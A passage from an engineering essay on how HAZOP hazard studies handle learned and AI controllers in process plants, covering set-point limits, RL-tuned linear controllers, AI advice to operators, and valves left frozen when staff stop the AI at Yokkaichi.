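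The reply is a good one, because conventional advanced control already uses a predictive model to give set points to the loops below it, and HAZOP teams have long been able to record a bad set point as a cause. If a learned layer wrongly sent the mixing tank a set point of 56 °C, the flows would go to 60 and 40 L/min, just as they did with the faulty thermometer. The control system can also restore much of the bounding argument by limiting the set points it accepts. If it accepts only those between 45 and 55 °C, a bad one can move the water at most 5 °C from its normal temperature, however strange the learned rule is.

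Limits on individual set points do not limit their combinations, though. Suppose the layer may also set the total flow anywhere from 80 to 120 L/min, and the boiler can heat 65 L/min. A request for 55 °C at the normal flow needs about 58 L/min of hot water, and a request for 120 L/min at the normal temperature needs 60, so the boiler can meet either one. A request for 55 °C at 120 L/min needs 70, and the hot supply starts to cool. A model predictive controller can include the boiler's capacity as an explicit limit. With a learned layer, someone has to build that check separately or make sure the training penalised such requests heavily enough.

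Learning can also work inside a conventional structure. Brandner and Lucia (2025), in *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control*, simulated an industrial batch polymerisation reactor. They kept the reactor's operating recipe and used reinforcement learning to adjust its parameters and those of the linear controllers beneath it. Performance approached that of optimal controllers, and the method needed much less data than ordinary reinforcement learning. A linear controller has the same gain for every reading, so an engineer can tell from the trained gains which way it will respond, even to a reading of 0 °C. The design restricts the control rule but keeps the direction of its response predictable, which is the assumption that matters most to the high and low entries.

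Advice to operators also leaves the hardware rows unchanged. In Abbas and colleagues' formaldehyde simulation, 47 participants dealt with plant upsets, some with AI recommendations and some without. The results suggested that the advice reduced perceived workload and improved awareness of the situation. A HAZOP team would record a wrong recommendation as a cause of operator error, which worksheets already include.

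But the reply does not cover the most prominent installations, at Yokkaichi and Fadhili, where the controllers act directly on the process. JSR's staff proposed the butadiene unit at Yokkaichi, where conventional loops and advanced control had failed to automate the two valves. Preferred Networks writes that its system adjusts 13 valves at once. That description does not specify whether the system sends positions to the valves or works through flow loops, so a HAZOP team would have to ask. According to Le Fil IA, the new CENTUM function also calculates control outputs. It looks much like an ordinary loop to operators, so a team could easily give it the same three entries.

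Those entries would be right for one event at Yokkaichi, when staff stop the AI. The staff told Yokogawa that they can do this if things go wrong and return to normal operation, which used to mean an operator adjusting these two valves by hand. Unless the engineers have programmed another response, both valves will stay where the AI left them until someone moves them. A HAZOP would record this as "output frozen" on two valves at once.
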